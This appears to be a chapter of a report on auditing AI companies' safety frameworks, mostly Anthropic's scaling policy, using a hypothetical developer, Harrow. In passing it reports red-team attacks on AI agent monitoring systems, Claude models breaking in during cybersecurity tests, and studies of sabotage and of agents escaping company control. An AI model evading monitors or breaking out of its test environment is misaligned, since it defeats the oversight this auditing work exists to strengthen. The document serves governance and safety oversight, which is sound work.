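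The auditor tested every release, so 2 late approvals out of 14 is an exact result for one year under one deployment system, but she shouldn't use it to predict that 14% of next year's approvals will be late. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings include the assumptions behind them and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. If Harrow replaces its deployment system in February, the 12 punctual approvals will be little evidence of how the new one performs.

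### When the responsible officer is the subject

An auditor normally shows the draft finding to the person who runs the control, who can correct errors and propose a fix. The final version goes to senior management and the board's audit committee. At Harrow the RSO runs the control, but the RSO also signed the September approval three weeks after the launch and didn't correct the Risk Report. The RSO therefore shouldn't be the first reader or decide how the company responds. The auditor should send the draft to the chair of the audit committee, who can choose someone else to answer for management.

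The RSO should still have a chance to correct the facts. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to do this without letting them unduly influence the conclusions. The RSO could comment in writing, and the committee could receive the comments with both drafts to see what changed and why.

At a company with rules like Anthropic's, the CEO is a poor substitute for the Responsible Scaling Officer. The two jointly approve Risk Reports and propose changes to the policy, so a finding about an inaccurate Risk Report concerns them both. If the CEO sits on the board, the other directors should discuss the finding without the CEO and ask somebody else to draft any policy change it calls for.

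Anthropic requires that a board member receive any staff report about the RSO. This rule does not cover audit findings, so the audit unit's charter should contain an equivalent one. An internal auditor is also a member of staff, so she could submit a finding about the RSO through the noncompliance channel, which would oblige Anthropic to investigate it. She could also ask the board to send the finding to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an external review of a Risk Report.

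The auditor should confirm the fixes herself, no matter who carries them out. In April, she could try to launch a harmless test model at Harrow without a signature.

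## The compliance reviews that companies have promised and laws require

An internal auditor's findings go to the board, and the public rarely sees them. Outsiders who want to know whether a company followed its own framework must trust the company's account or rely on an outside reviewer. Anthropic promised an outside review in 2024. Few competitors have promised anything as specific, but lawmakers have begun to require outside audits.

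### Anthropic's yearly review

In version 3.4 of its RSP, Anthropic promises to commission a third-party review "on approximately an annual basis" of whether it kept the policy's "main procedural commitments". The review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it would leave out substance tests, such as checking whether a Risk Report's ratings were right.

Anthropic promises only to commission the review, so a signed engagement letter would arguably be enough even if the reviewer never finished. It doesn't promise to publish the result or give it to the board, and it doesn't list the main commitments. In the same section, for example, Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. A reviewer could test this by reading the contract templates and any individually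 negotiated exit agreements. If Anthropic doesn't count this promise among the main commitments, probably nobody outside the company will check it.

Anthropic sets much stricter terms for the outsiders who review its Risk Reports than for its compliance reviewer. Risk Report reviewers must know how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and have reasons to be candid, and the Trust must approve the choice. They may also publish concerns about Anthropic's conduct during the review. The compliance reviewer only has to be a third party, so Anthropic could hire a law firm that already advises it on the policy. An auditor couldn't call that a breach but could recommend that the board apply the stricter terms to both reviews.

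The clause goes back to version 2.0, of October 2024. Under version 2.2, which was in force until February 2026, Anthropic expected to revise the list of commitments under review, since nobody had done such a review for a scaling policy before. It also said it would carry out the same kind of review internally on a more regular cadence, which on a plain reading meant more than once a year. The internal review is now a separate promise, and Anthropic only has to do it "regularly". The changelog entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4 don't mention the change, so it most likely came with the February rewrite. An auditor covering all of 2026 therefore has a firmer criterion for the internal review in January and most of February than for the rest of the year.

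Counting from October 15, 2024, Anthropic was due to commission one review by about October 2025 and another by about October 2026. No such review appears to be public. As of May 26, 2026, Anthropic's log of changes to its policy had no entry about one, and the only assessment of overall adherence it listed was Anthropic's own review from October 2024.

This doesn't prove a breach, because Anthropic never promised to publish the review. An internal auditor could settle the question quickly with the engagement letter, the list of commitments the reviewer tested, the final report and a recorded interpretation of "approximately". Allowing three months beyond the twelve seems generous, and would mean Anthropic had to sign the first engagement letter by mid-January 2026.

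### Internal audit and the share offering

The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit unit, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic has applied to list, does not. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, opens with a long account of who controls the company, which doesn't mention internal audit. Companies usually describe their audit committees in the section on management, so an auditor would check that section next, and again in each amended filing.

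Once its shares trade, Anthropic will need an audit committee of independent directors, after a transition period, and will have to assess its controls over financial reporting. Those rules concern the company's accounts, so a unit set up to satisfy them might never review a Risk Report. Its charter therefore has to include the safety framework.

The filing is also relevant to who should receive a safety finding. Dario Amodei, the CEO, sits on the board, and Daniela Amodei, the President, chairs it, so a finding sent to the board about a Risk Report that the CEO approved would reach the CEO too. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can generally elect and remove the directors who will hold a majority of the authorised board seats. It would be better for an audit committee drawn from those directors to receive findings first.

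### What the other frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues give the best comparison across companies. They checked 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. For each criterion in each framework, they gave a percentage score, quoted the supporting text, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

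On internal audit, Microsoft scored 50%, and Anthropic and G42 scored 25%. On external audit, G42 scored 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% and Microsoft 10%. Microsoft probably scored higher on internal than external audit because of its age. A large listed company already has internal auditors, and Microsoft's framework provides for oversight by the company's existing internal audit function and board. Anthropic had promised an outside review but described no standing audit unit.

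These percentages rate only what a company has written, so G42's 90% doesn't mean that an audit has taken place. The scoring also involves judgment, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A high score for external audit needn't mean that anyone will check compliance. OpenAI got 50%, although its 2025 framework leaves third-party evaluation to the company's discretion, and an outsider who tests a model isn't checking whether the company followed its procedures.

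The assessment came out in December 2025, so Anthropic's figures can't reflect any text later than version 2.2, and the 75% isn't a rating of version 3.4. The current policy might score higher on external audit, because the Trust can now ask for outside review of a Risk Report, and lower on internal audit, because its wording on internal reviews is looser. OpenAI's figure is less likely to be out of date, since the company doesn't appear to have replaced its April 2025 framework.

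Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of any competitor on each criterion. On governance, which includes audit, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%, the widest gap of the four areas they scored. They suggest that governance can borrow from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still developing. That seems right for audit, because a company can commission a compliance review without waiting for those methods to improve.

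### How to design a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, examine the choices that Anthropic's clause leaves open. They think third-party reviews can make companies more likely to follow their frameworks and can reassure people inside and outside the company. They also see risks to information security, added cost and damage to the company's reputation, but argue that practices from other industries can reduce all three.

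Security is less of a concern in a procedural review than in a test of a model, because the reviewer mostly needs dates, names, version numbers and signatures, not the model's weights. The risk to the company's reputation is a more serious obstacle, since it gives the company a reason to keep the review narrow. A written finding that the company broke its framework could also become evidence against it where the law enforces that framework, as California's does. The company could limit that legal risk by running the review through lawyers, whose advice is often confidential. The board would still learn the result, but the public might not.

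Homewood and colleagues break the design into six questions and suggest a "minimalist", a "more ambitious" and a "comprehensive" approach to each. The table shows how those levels might look at Harrow, the invented developer. Its entries are not the options given in the paper.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | One firm that management picks | An audit firm working with AI specialists, which the audit committee picks | Several reviewers, with the trust's approval |
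| What can they see? | Policies, signed forms and interviews that Harrow arranges | System logs and interviews of the reviewers' choosing | Direct access to systems, with tests the reviewers repeat |
| How do they judge compliance? | Pass or fail on a short list | Every testable commitment, with the recorded interpretations | The same, plus whether the procedures are good enough to keep the promises |
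| What does Harrow publish? | That a review took place | A summary that includes every breach | The full report, with redactions the reviewers accept |
| What happens next? | The board receives the report | Management answers each finding by a set date | An unresolved serious finding holds up the next release |
| When? | Once a year | Once a year and after any serious incident | Once a year, with access in between |

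Anthropic's clause partly answers three of these questions. The reviewer is external, the review happens about once a year, and compliance means following procedures. A review that was minimalist on every row would satisfy the clause.

The way a reviewer judges compliance affects the wording of the conclusion. The assurance standard ISAE 3000 has two levels. With reasonable assurance, the reviewer states an opinion, for instance that the company complied in all material respects. With limited assurance, the reviewer does less work and states only that nothing came to light to suggest otherwise. In a separate type of engagement, called agreed-upon procedures, the reviewer carries out steps agreed with the client and reports the findings without giving any opinion.

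Suppose Harrow commissions a review of the year in which its RSO approved 12 of 14 releases on time. For reasonable assurance, the reviewer would have to decide whether two late approvals are material and look for releases missing from Harrow's register. With agreed-upon procedures, Harrow could ask the reviewer to check only the 13 releases on the register. The reviewer would correctly report that 12 were approved on time and one was three days late, but would not report the September variant, the worse of the two failures, because it is not on the register.

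Agreed-upon procedures are still useful for a framework with many vague clauses, because the reviewer doesn't have to treat a word like "promptly" as if it had a settled meaning. But whoever picks the steps largely decides the result, so the audit committee should pick them, and Harrow should publish the list with the findings.

### What laws and pledges add

The firmest legal duty is in Illinois, where Senate Bill 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. These audits still need a criterion, so the compliance team should work out from the Act's definitions whether the auditor will test the company against its published framework, the Act's own requirements, or both, and who counts as independent. Anthropic would also need to establish whether the audit covers the RSP or only the Frontier Compliance Framework. If it covers only the compliance framework, the review Anthropic itself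 commissions will be the only outside check on promises that appear solely in the RSP.

Companies also have to start preparing before the audit date. If the first audit looks back over twelve months, some of the evidence will date from 2027, and a company that isn't logging approvals by then can't recreate the log later.

In Europe, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk can show that they meet the AI Act by signing the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it, and Meta declined. In its Safety and Security chapter, signatories undertake to assess their framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think that the framework, or their adherence to it, has materially weakened. The assessment has two parts:

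- **Adequacy.** Whether the framework's processes and measures are appropriate for the risks.
- **Adherence.** Any cases since the last assessment in which the company didn't follow the framework, the reasons for them, and plans to fix the problem if it could recur.

Signatories do this assessment themselves. The Code also requires them to make someone, such as the head of internal audit, responsible for providing assurance to the board or another independent body. That person should be supported by an internal audit function or its equivalent, and by external assurance "as appropriate", which lets the company decide how much outside checking it needs. Under a separate duty, signatories must in many cases use independent outside evaluators, but those evaluators test models.

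The Code sets a maximum of 12 months between reviews for whichever document Anthropic uses as its framework under the Code. The RSP sets no maximum, so an internal auditor could propose 12 months as the recorded interpretation of "regularly" in the RSP. Management would find it awkward to argue that its own policy needs less frequent review than the legal one.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 29, 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor should still put the pledge on the register, because the company made it publicly. The board committee may be the most useful part, since a company without a safety audit unit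 would have a body for a new unit to report to.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* summarises legislation that Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, proposed in November 2026. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and regulators could block training or release if they found the risk unacceptable. Amodei also wants mandatory independent audits. His case would be more persuasive if Anthropic published the compliance review it promised in 2024, or explained why it has none to publish.

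### Preparing for an outside reviewer

An internal auditor can save an outside reviewer months of work, and can also bias the review without meaning to. She should hand over material that lets the reviewer disagree with her:

1. The whole register, with the proposed "main" commitments marked and a reason for each omission.
2. Every version of the framework in force during the period. A review of October 2025 to October 2026 at Anthropic would span six, from 2.2 to 3.4.
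3. The recorded interpretations, including the readings that she and management rejected.
4. Her lists of releases, determinations and reports, with the sources she built them from.
5. Her earlier findings, and whether she confirmed the fixes herself.

The auditor can also run the tests herself a few months before the review. This gives the company time to fix a weak control, but it also tempts people to alter old records. If the dry run turns up a missing approval from March, the RSO should explain the gap in a note dated the day it is written, because adding a signature to the old form would destroy the evidence. The auditor should copy the records before she tells anyone what she found. She should also stay out of the reviewer's interviews, because staff are less likely to contradict her account in front of her.

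Financial auditors have long had to decide how far to trust a client's internal auditors. Under International Standard on Auditing 610, they assess whether the internal audit unit's position and policies support its objectivity, whether its staff are competent, and whether it works in a disciplined way, with quality control. They must do more of the work themselves when it requires more judgment or the risk is higher, and they must repeat some of the internal auditors' tests. The standard doesn't bind people who review safety frameworks, but the same reasoning applies to them.

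At Harrow, a reviewer could reasonably use the internal auditor's comparison of server logs with classifier logs, after repeating it for a few days of traffic. The reviewer shouldn't rely on her view of whether the comparison with competitors played "a major role" in a decision to release, because that is a judgment about the conduct of the most senior people at her own employer. Harrow's copy of Anthropic's policy also includes the promise of a regular internal review. If the audit unit carries out that review, the reviewer has to test it without the unit's help.

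The reviewer should state the limits of repeating tests. Suppose Harrow's internal auditor checked 120 exemptions from the classifier and passed them all. The reviewer picks 30 at random, repeats the checks and agrees every time. If 10 of the 120 results were wrong, a sample of 30 would miss all of them about 5% of the time, so the reviewer can be fairly confident that fewer than 10 are wrong. That may be enough for exemptions held by Harrow's own staff, but if a single wrong exemption could give a stranger unfiltered answers about biological weapons, the reviewer should check all 120.

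Regulators and the public have even less to go on, because they can't repeat any of the tests. They can rely on internal audit only as far as an outside reviewer has examined it and reported the result. The reviewer's report should therefore identify each conclusion that depends on the internal auditors' work and describe how much of that work the reviewer repeated. It should also name who chose the reviewer and list the commitments the review left out.

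## Whether an audit can test substance or only process

A reviewer who repeats every check of dates and signatures still can't tell the board whether the company decided well. Anthropic's promised compliance review deliberately excludes that question and covers only procedure, "not substantive outcomes". But there are several steps between confirming a signature and judging a decision, and an auditor can do some of them without expertise in AI risk. The table gives five levels of testing, with a Risk Report as the example.

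| Level | What the auditor would establish | Who can do it | Agreed standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The step was done | Both approvers signed, and the report is public | Internal audit alone | The policy itself |
| It was done properly and on time | They signed the final version, with the original comments attached, within the limit | Internal audit alone | The policy, plus recorded interpretations |
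| Reasons were recorded | A dated document explains why the company rated the risk "low" | Internal audit alone | Patchy, because few clauses require reasons |
| The evidence supports the reasons | The tests and surveys show what the company claims they show | Internal audit for sources and sums, specialists for the inference | None in common use |
| The judgement or safeguard is right | The risk really is low, and the classifiers stop capable attackers | Specialists | None for how much risk is acceptable |

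For most safety promises, even specialists would have to choose their own standard. Anthropic's promise about its classifiers is a partial exception in the last row, because testers can compare the current system with the older one named in the promise.

### A defensible rating on inadequate evidence

The best worked example of testing evidence against reasons comes from outside Anthropic. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic spent about five pages on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, could cause a catastrophe by automating research, and rated that risk very low. Its tests of how well models work on their own were mostly no longer useful because models already scored near the top. It therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, who judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around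 it.

METR began reviewing the section on March 6. Anthropic gave it an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for faster research, the survey questions, and details of how the company had followed up on the answers. METR could also use material from an earlier review, including five redacted passages of a different report and answers to more than two dozen questions. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

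METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The lowest answer staff could choose on the main question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would all have picked that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold.

Five of the 16 had first chosen something higher. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. It thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, and Anthropic had followed up only on the answers that implied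 more risk.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. METR answered that progress could speed up dramatically without full automation, for example if models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early proxy for other dangerous fields, such as weapons research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument.

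Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any risky field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey count and to describe the assumed tool improvements as "modest", as the questionnaire had. On May 8, METR (2026) published an updated review alongside the original. The update omits those two objections, and METR recommended that readers use the original. Both versions include the objections to the answer options and to the argument.

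An internal auditor could have found some of these problems. Noticing the miscount of the 16 answers took no knowledge of AI, yet the error was still in the report in late April, after Anthropic had reviewed it internally. Anyone who read the questionnaire before the results would also have seen that its lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50%. But the auditor probably wouldn't have noticed that partial automation could be nearly as dangerous as full automation, and she couldn't have supplied the outside evidence that persuaded METR.

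A report can also pass at one level and fail at another. The rating seems to have been right even though the evidence for it was poor, so an audit of the outcome alone would have passed the report. The same survey might have produced a wrong rating for a more capable model.

### The case for stopping at process

An internal auditor has no settled measure for judging a risk rating. This was still true in November 2026, when METR published a much deeper study. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. METR's main estimate, as Mowshowitz summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to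 October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the speed-up.

Anthropic's threshold is also defined by a doubling, though against different baselines, so METR's range extends well above and below the relevant factor of two. Experts had also been surprised. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If people with months of access are this unsure, an internal auditor who overruled the safety team would be replacing an uncertain judgement with a less informed one.

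Few people have the expertise to test the substance of a company's safety judgements. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's judgement that the model couldn't stand in for rare weapons expertise may have depended on fewer than ten outside experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. An audit unit that wanted its own specialists would recruit from the same small group, and perhaps from the company's safety team.

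Internal audit's judgement could also replace the safety team's. If the audit unit endorses the rating in a Risk Report every year, the safety team may start to write for the auditor, the approvers can point to the endorsement if something goes wrong, and the unit has to audit decisions it helped to make. The board would then have lost the one group that could give it a neutral account of how the decision was made.

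These are good reasons for internal audit not to issue its own risk ratings, but much weaker reasons to ignore the evidence. For each important claim, an auditor can ask what result would have led the company to write the opposite. No set of answers to the survey could have shown that the chance was very low, and an auditor could have reported that without any opinion on what Opus 4.6 could do.

METR graded the reasoning and the clarity of the evidence separately from whether it agreed with each claim. An issue was "significant" if it created meaningful uncertainty about a claim, and "critical" if it was severe enough to make METR disagree with the conclusion. METR found several significant issues and no critical ones. Internal audit could use the same method, grading the reasoning and the clarity of the evidence itself and leaving specialists to judge whether they agree with each claim.

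### The case for going further

A company can document a decision fully and still get it wrong. Even if every signature on Anthropic's February Risk Report was in order, its "very low" rating for known biological and chemical weapons was wrong, because the company had overlooked the contractor platforms.

In a subtler example from the August report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment after incidents in cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web, while maintaining that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating of "very low". It recorded uncertainty as the reason for the change, so it would pass a test that checks for a recorded reason. But if the rating can change while the arguments stay the same, a board would want to know how much the rating depends on the arguments.

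Mowshowitz makes a related complaint that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points in the report but leaves its conclusions unchanged. An auditor could test this by listing every limitation the report admits and asking the drafters which part of the rating accounts for each one.

Tests of safeguards can also require few people and little time. METR's *Updates*, its running list of publications, describes two three-week exercises. In one, a METR staff member attacked part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing its AI agents. In the other, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's monitoring. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. An auditor who only compared logs could have shown that the monitors were running the whole time without finding those vulnerabilities.

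Criticism of process audits is older than AI companies. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing had spread through British public life as auditors moved from checking an organisation's work to checking its systems of control. In his account, organisations then reshaped themselves to be easy to audit, and the audits reassured people more than they informed them. Power wrote that staff may keep the audit away from the real work, so that the paperwork satisfies the auditor and changes nothing, or that the audit's measures may come to determine how the real work is done.

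At an AI company, an audit could produce a record of approvals that no engineer reads. It could also distort the safety work itself, which worries people less but probably should worry them more. If auditors reward numbers they can recompute, a safety team has a reason to prefer tests that give stable numbers over exploratory tests that might find something new. Power's criticism therefore also applies to an audit that tries to measure substance with whatever numbers are available.

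### Facebook's privacy assessments

Regulators in other fields have already asked auditors to certify more than procedure. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2012 settlement order over Facebook's privacy practices required the company to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for twenty years. The assessor had to certify that the privacy controls worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

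The accounting firm PwC carried out the early assessments. It concluded that the controls had worked effectively throughout the period from February 2015 to February 2017. In December 2015, the Guardian had reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, was using data that an outside app had collected from Facebook users and their friends. Facebook later estimated that this affected up to 87 million people. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had violated the order, in part because it had not properly vetted app developers, and the company agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty.

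PwC examined a statement by Facebook's management about the privacy programme, using criteria specific to the company, so management had a large say in what counted as good enough. The certificate read like a judgement that users' data was safe, but PwC's work mostly showed that the controls Facebook had described were operating. This is arguably worse than an audit openly presented as a process audit, because readers thought PwC had tested whether the data was safe.

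Since the 2019 settlement, the assessor has had to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and can't rely mainly on management's assertions. The results have become less favourable to the company. In May 2023 the FTC announced that the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the programme, and proposed tougher restrictions on Meta (formerly Facebook). Meta disputed the FTC's case.

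This history supports going further, though only part of the way. Nobody had found an agreed measure of how much privacy is enough, but the assessor found more after the FTC insisted on better evidence. That demand corresponds to asking whether the evidence supports the reasons.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Auditors test some very broad duties. A platform must "diligently" identify the systemic risks of its service, such as harm to elections or children, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

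The Act attaches no numbers to those adjectives. The European Commission's detailed rules, adopted in October 2023, still require the auditor to reach a reasonable level of assurance on each duty. The platform must hand over the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor must choose criteria and describe them in the report. Audit firms therefore had to define benchmarks for words that lawmakers had left open when preparing the first round of reports, which came out in late 2024.

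This is the problem of recorded interpretations on a larger scale. The Act shows that auditors can test broad duties without an agreed standard if they first write down their own. But two firms with different benchmarks could reach different opinions about the same conduct. One might count a measure as "effective" if it reduced the harm, and the other if the platform had a reasonable plan for it.

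An audit charter for an AI company could copy two features of the EU's Digital Services Act. First, the auditor must publish its criteria along with its opinion, so readers can object to the benchmark as well as the result. Second, the platform must respond by a deadline. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor recommends specific measures, and the platform has one month to adopt a report that explains how it will carry them out or justifies doing something else. The Commission can also investigate a platform and disagree with its auditor. AI companies' frameworks have no equivalent check, so an audit of one is likely to be the final judgment until something goes wrong.

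### How sure the auditor is

The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose could have prevented some of the confusion over Facebook. The first level reflects the best current practice in AI, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. The second is a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess the whole company rather than a single system.

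These levels measure how much confidence an audit deserves, whatever its subject, so they don't correspond to the five in the table. An auditor could be almost certain that the CEO signed a Risk Report but have only weak grounds for believing its rating. She should therefore tell the board, for each conclusion, how far she tested and how much she took on trust. PwC's conclusion would then have been described as an opinion on effectiveness that depended heavily on management's own criteria.

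Brundage and colleagues recognise Power's problem and warn that auditing could turn into "a checkbox exercise". They want auditors to define their own criteria and measures instead of only validating the company's. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises financial auditors in the United States. Three of the listed contributors worked at METR, which now does this kind of assessment, so they have a stake in the idea as well as experience of it.

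### Evaluators with employee access

Outsiders have reviewed Anthropic's risk arguments since 2025. That October, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk of catastrophe from the company's deployed models acting against their developers was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a review by METR, which had read the unredacted report and a draft of the internal review, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a similar report on Opus 4.6.

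On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement with METR. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The aim, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic can't publish information that would help attackers or competitors, so outsiders examine it and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

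METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove only limited categories of material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR may describe what kind of material the company removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

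UA.News also describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but can still publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results. These limits are concerning because SecureBio reviews biological weapons risk, where Anthropic has already had to correct a rating. According to SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report, to reach public conclusions an outside assessor would need all the non-public data behind the company's determination and answers to follow-up questions.

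SecureBio also keeps some of its test tasks secret from everyone and regularly compares models' scores on them with scores on the rest, so it can tell if a model has seen the questions. On its private tests, it gives companies summary scores without the solutions, which makes it hard for a developer to train a model to pass. An internal auditor who commissions a substance test could ask for the same precautions.

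METR's reviews of the August Risk Report were the first since the announcement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report and was done under an older agreement rather than the new terms. METR published its review of the automated-research section on November 5, together with its assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The table compares these with the May review.

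| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report (May 8) | A supplement on the evidence, answers to questions | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Misalignment, August report (October 20) | The internal report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Research acceleration at Anthropic (November 5) | Extensive non-public data | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

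Redactions increased with access, as one would expect, since reviewers who see more have more confidential information they could reveal. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust, and Mowshowitz particularly regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

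METR's November statement describes a right to redact any non-public information, which is far broader than the categories announced in October. Like the misalignment review, the work may have fallen under an earlier agreement. If it didn't, the new categories are less narrow than they sound. An auditor inside Anthropic could check by reading the contract. As of November 23, METR had listed no later review of Anthropic, so it's too early to know how the October terms work in practice.

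### What each can do that the other can't

METR can publish its opinions, while an internal auditor can generally report them only to the board. METR's view that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold was public five days before the company's securities filing on automated research, though the timing doesn't show that METR's review caused the filing.

METR can also compare companies. It worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside a company escape its control. An auditor employed by one of these companies will never see how the others manage that risk. METR's staff are also unlikely to share that auditor's stake in the company's share price. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company, whereas employees of a company about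 to go public often do.

The prospect of outside review sometimes helps. Anthropic found the three break-ins it reported in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. An internal auditor who asked for a complete list of test runs might have prompted the same discovery months earlier.

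In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, objected that six people can't read everything. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, and Krell answered that banks get whole teams of them, with rotating staff and decades of established process. The objection is fair, but it applies most to coverage. Six experts are enough to examine one argument about automated research closely, but far too few to check whether every release had its approval.

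Internal audit has better coverage than an outside evaluator. Its staff can work through the whole register, including routine items such as exit agreements and quarterly board updates, and they can follow a control through a full year. They can ordinarily see legally privileged documents and reports of noncompliance, subject to the board's rules. An evaluator's access also depends on the company's continued consent. The Trust can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, but it hadn't done so for the August report when Mowshowitz wrote about it, so METR's reviews of that report apparently happened because Anthropic wanted them.

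Giving outsiders more access also creates a security risk, which internal audit can help manage. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Since METR staff now have Anthropic hardware, internal audit could include their accounts in its routine access tests, as long as it doesn't look at what METR is investigating.

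Internal audit is also better placed to follow up. METR recommended that Anthropic survey more staff, use neutral wording, and add an answer option for probabilities below 1%. METR can only see whether the next survey is better and write about it if it isn't. An internal auditor can ask management for a named owner and a deadline for each recommendation, or a written reason for refusing it, and report overdue ones to the audit committee.
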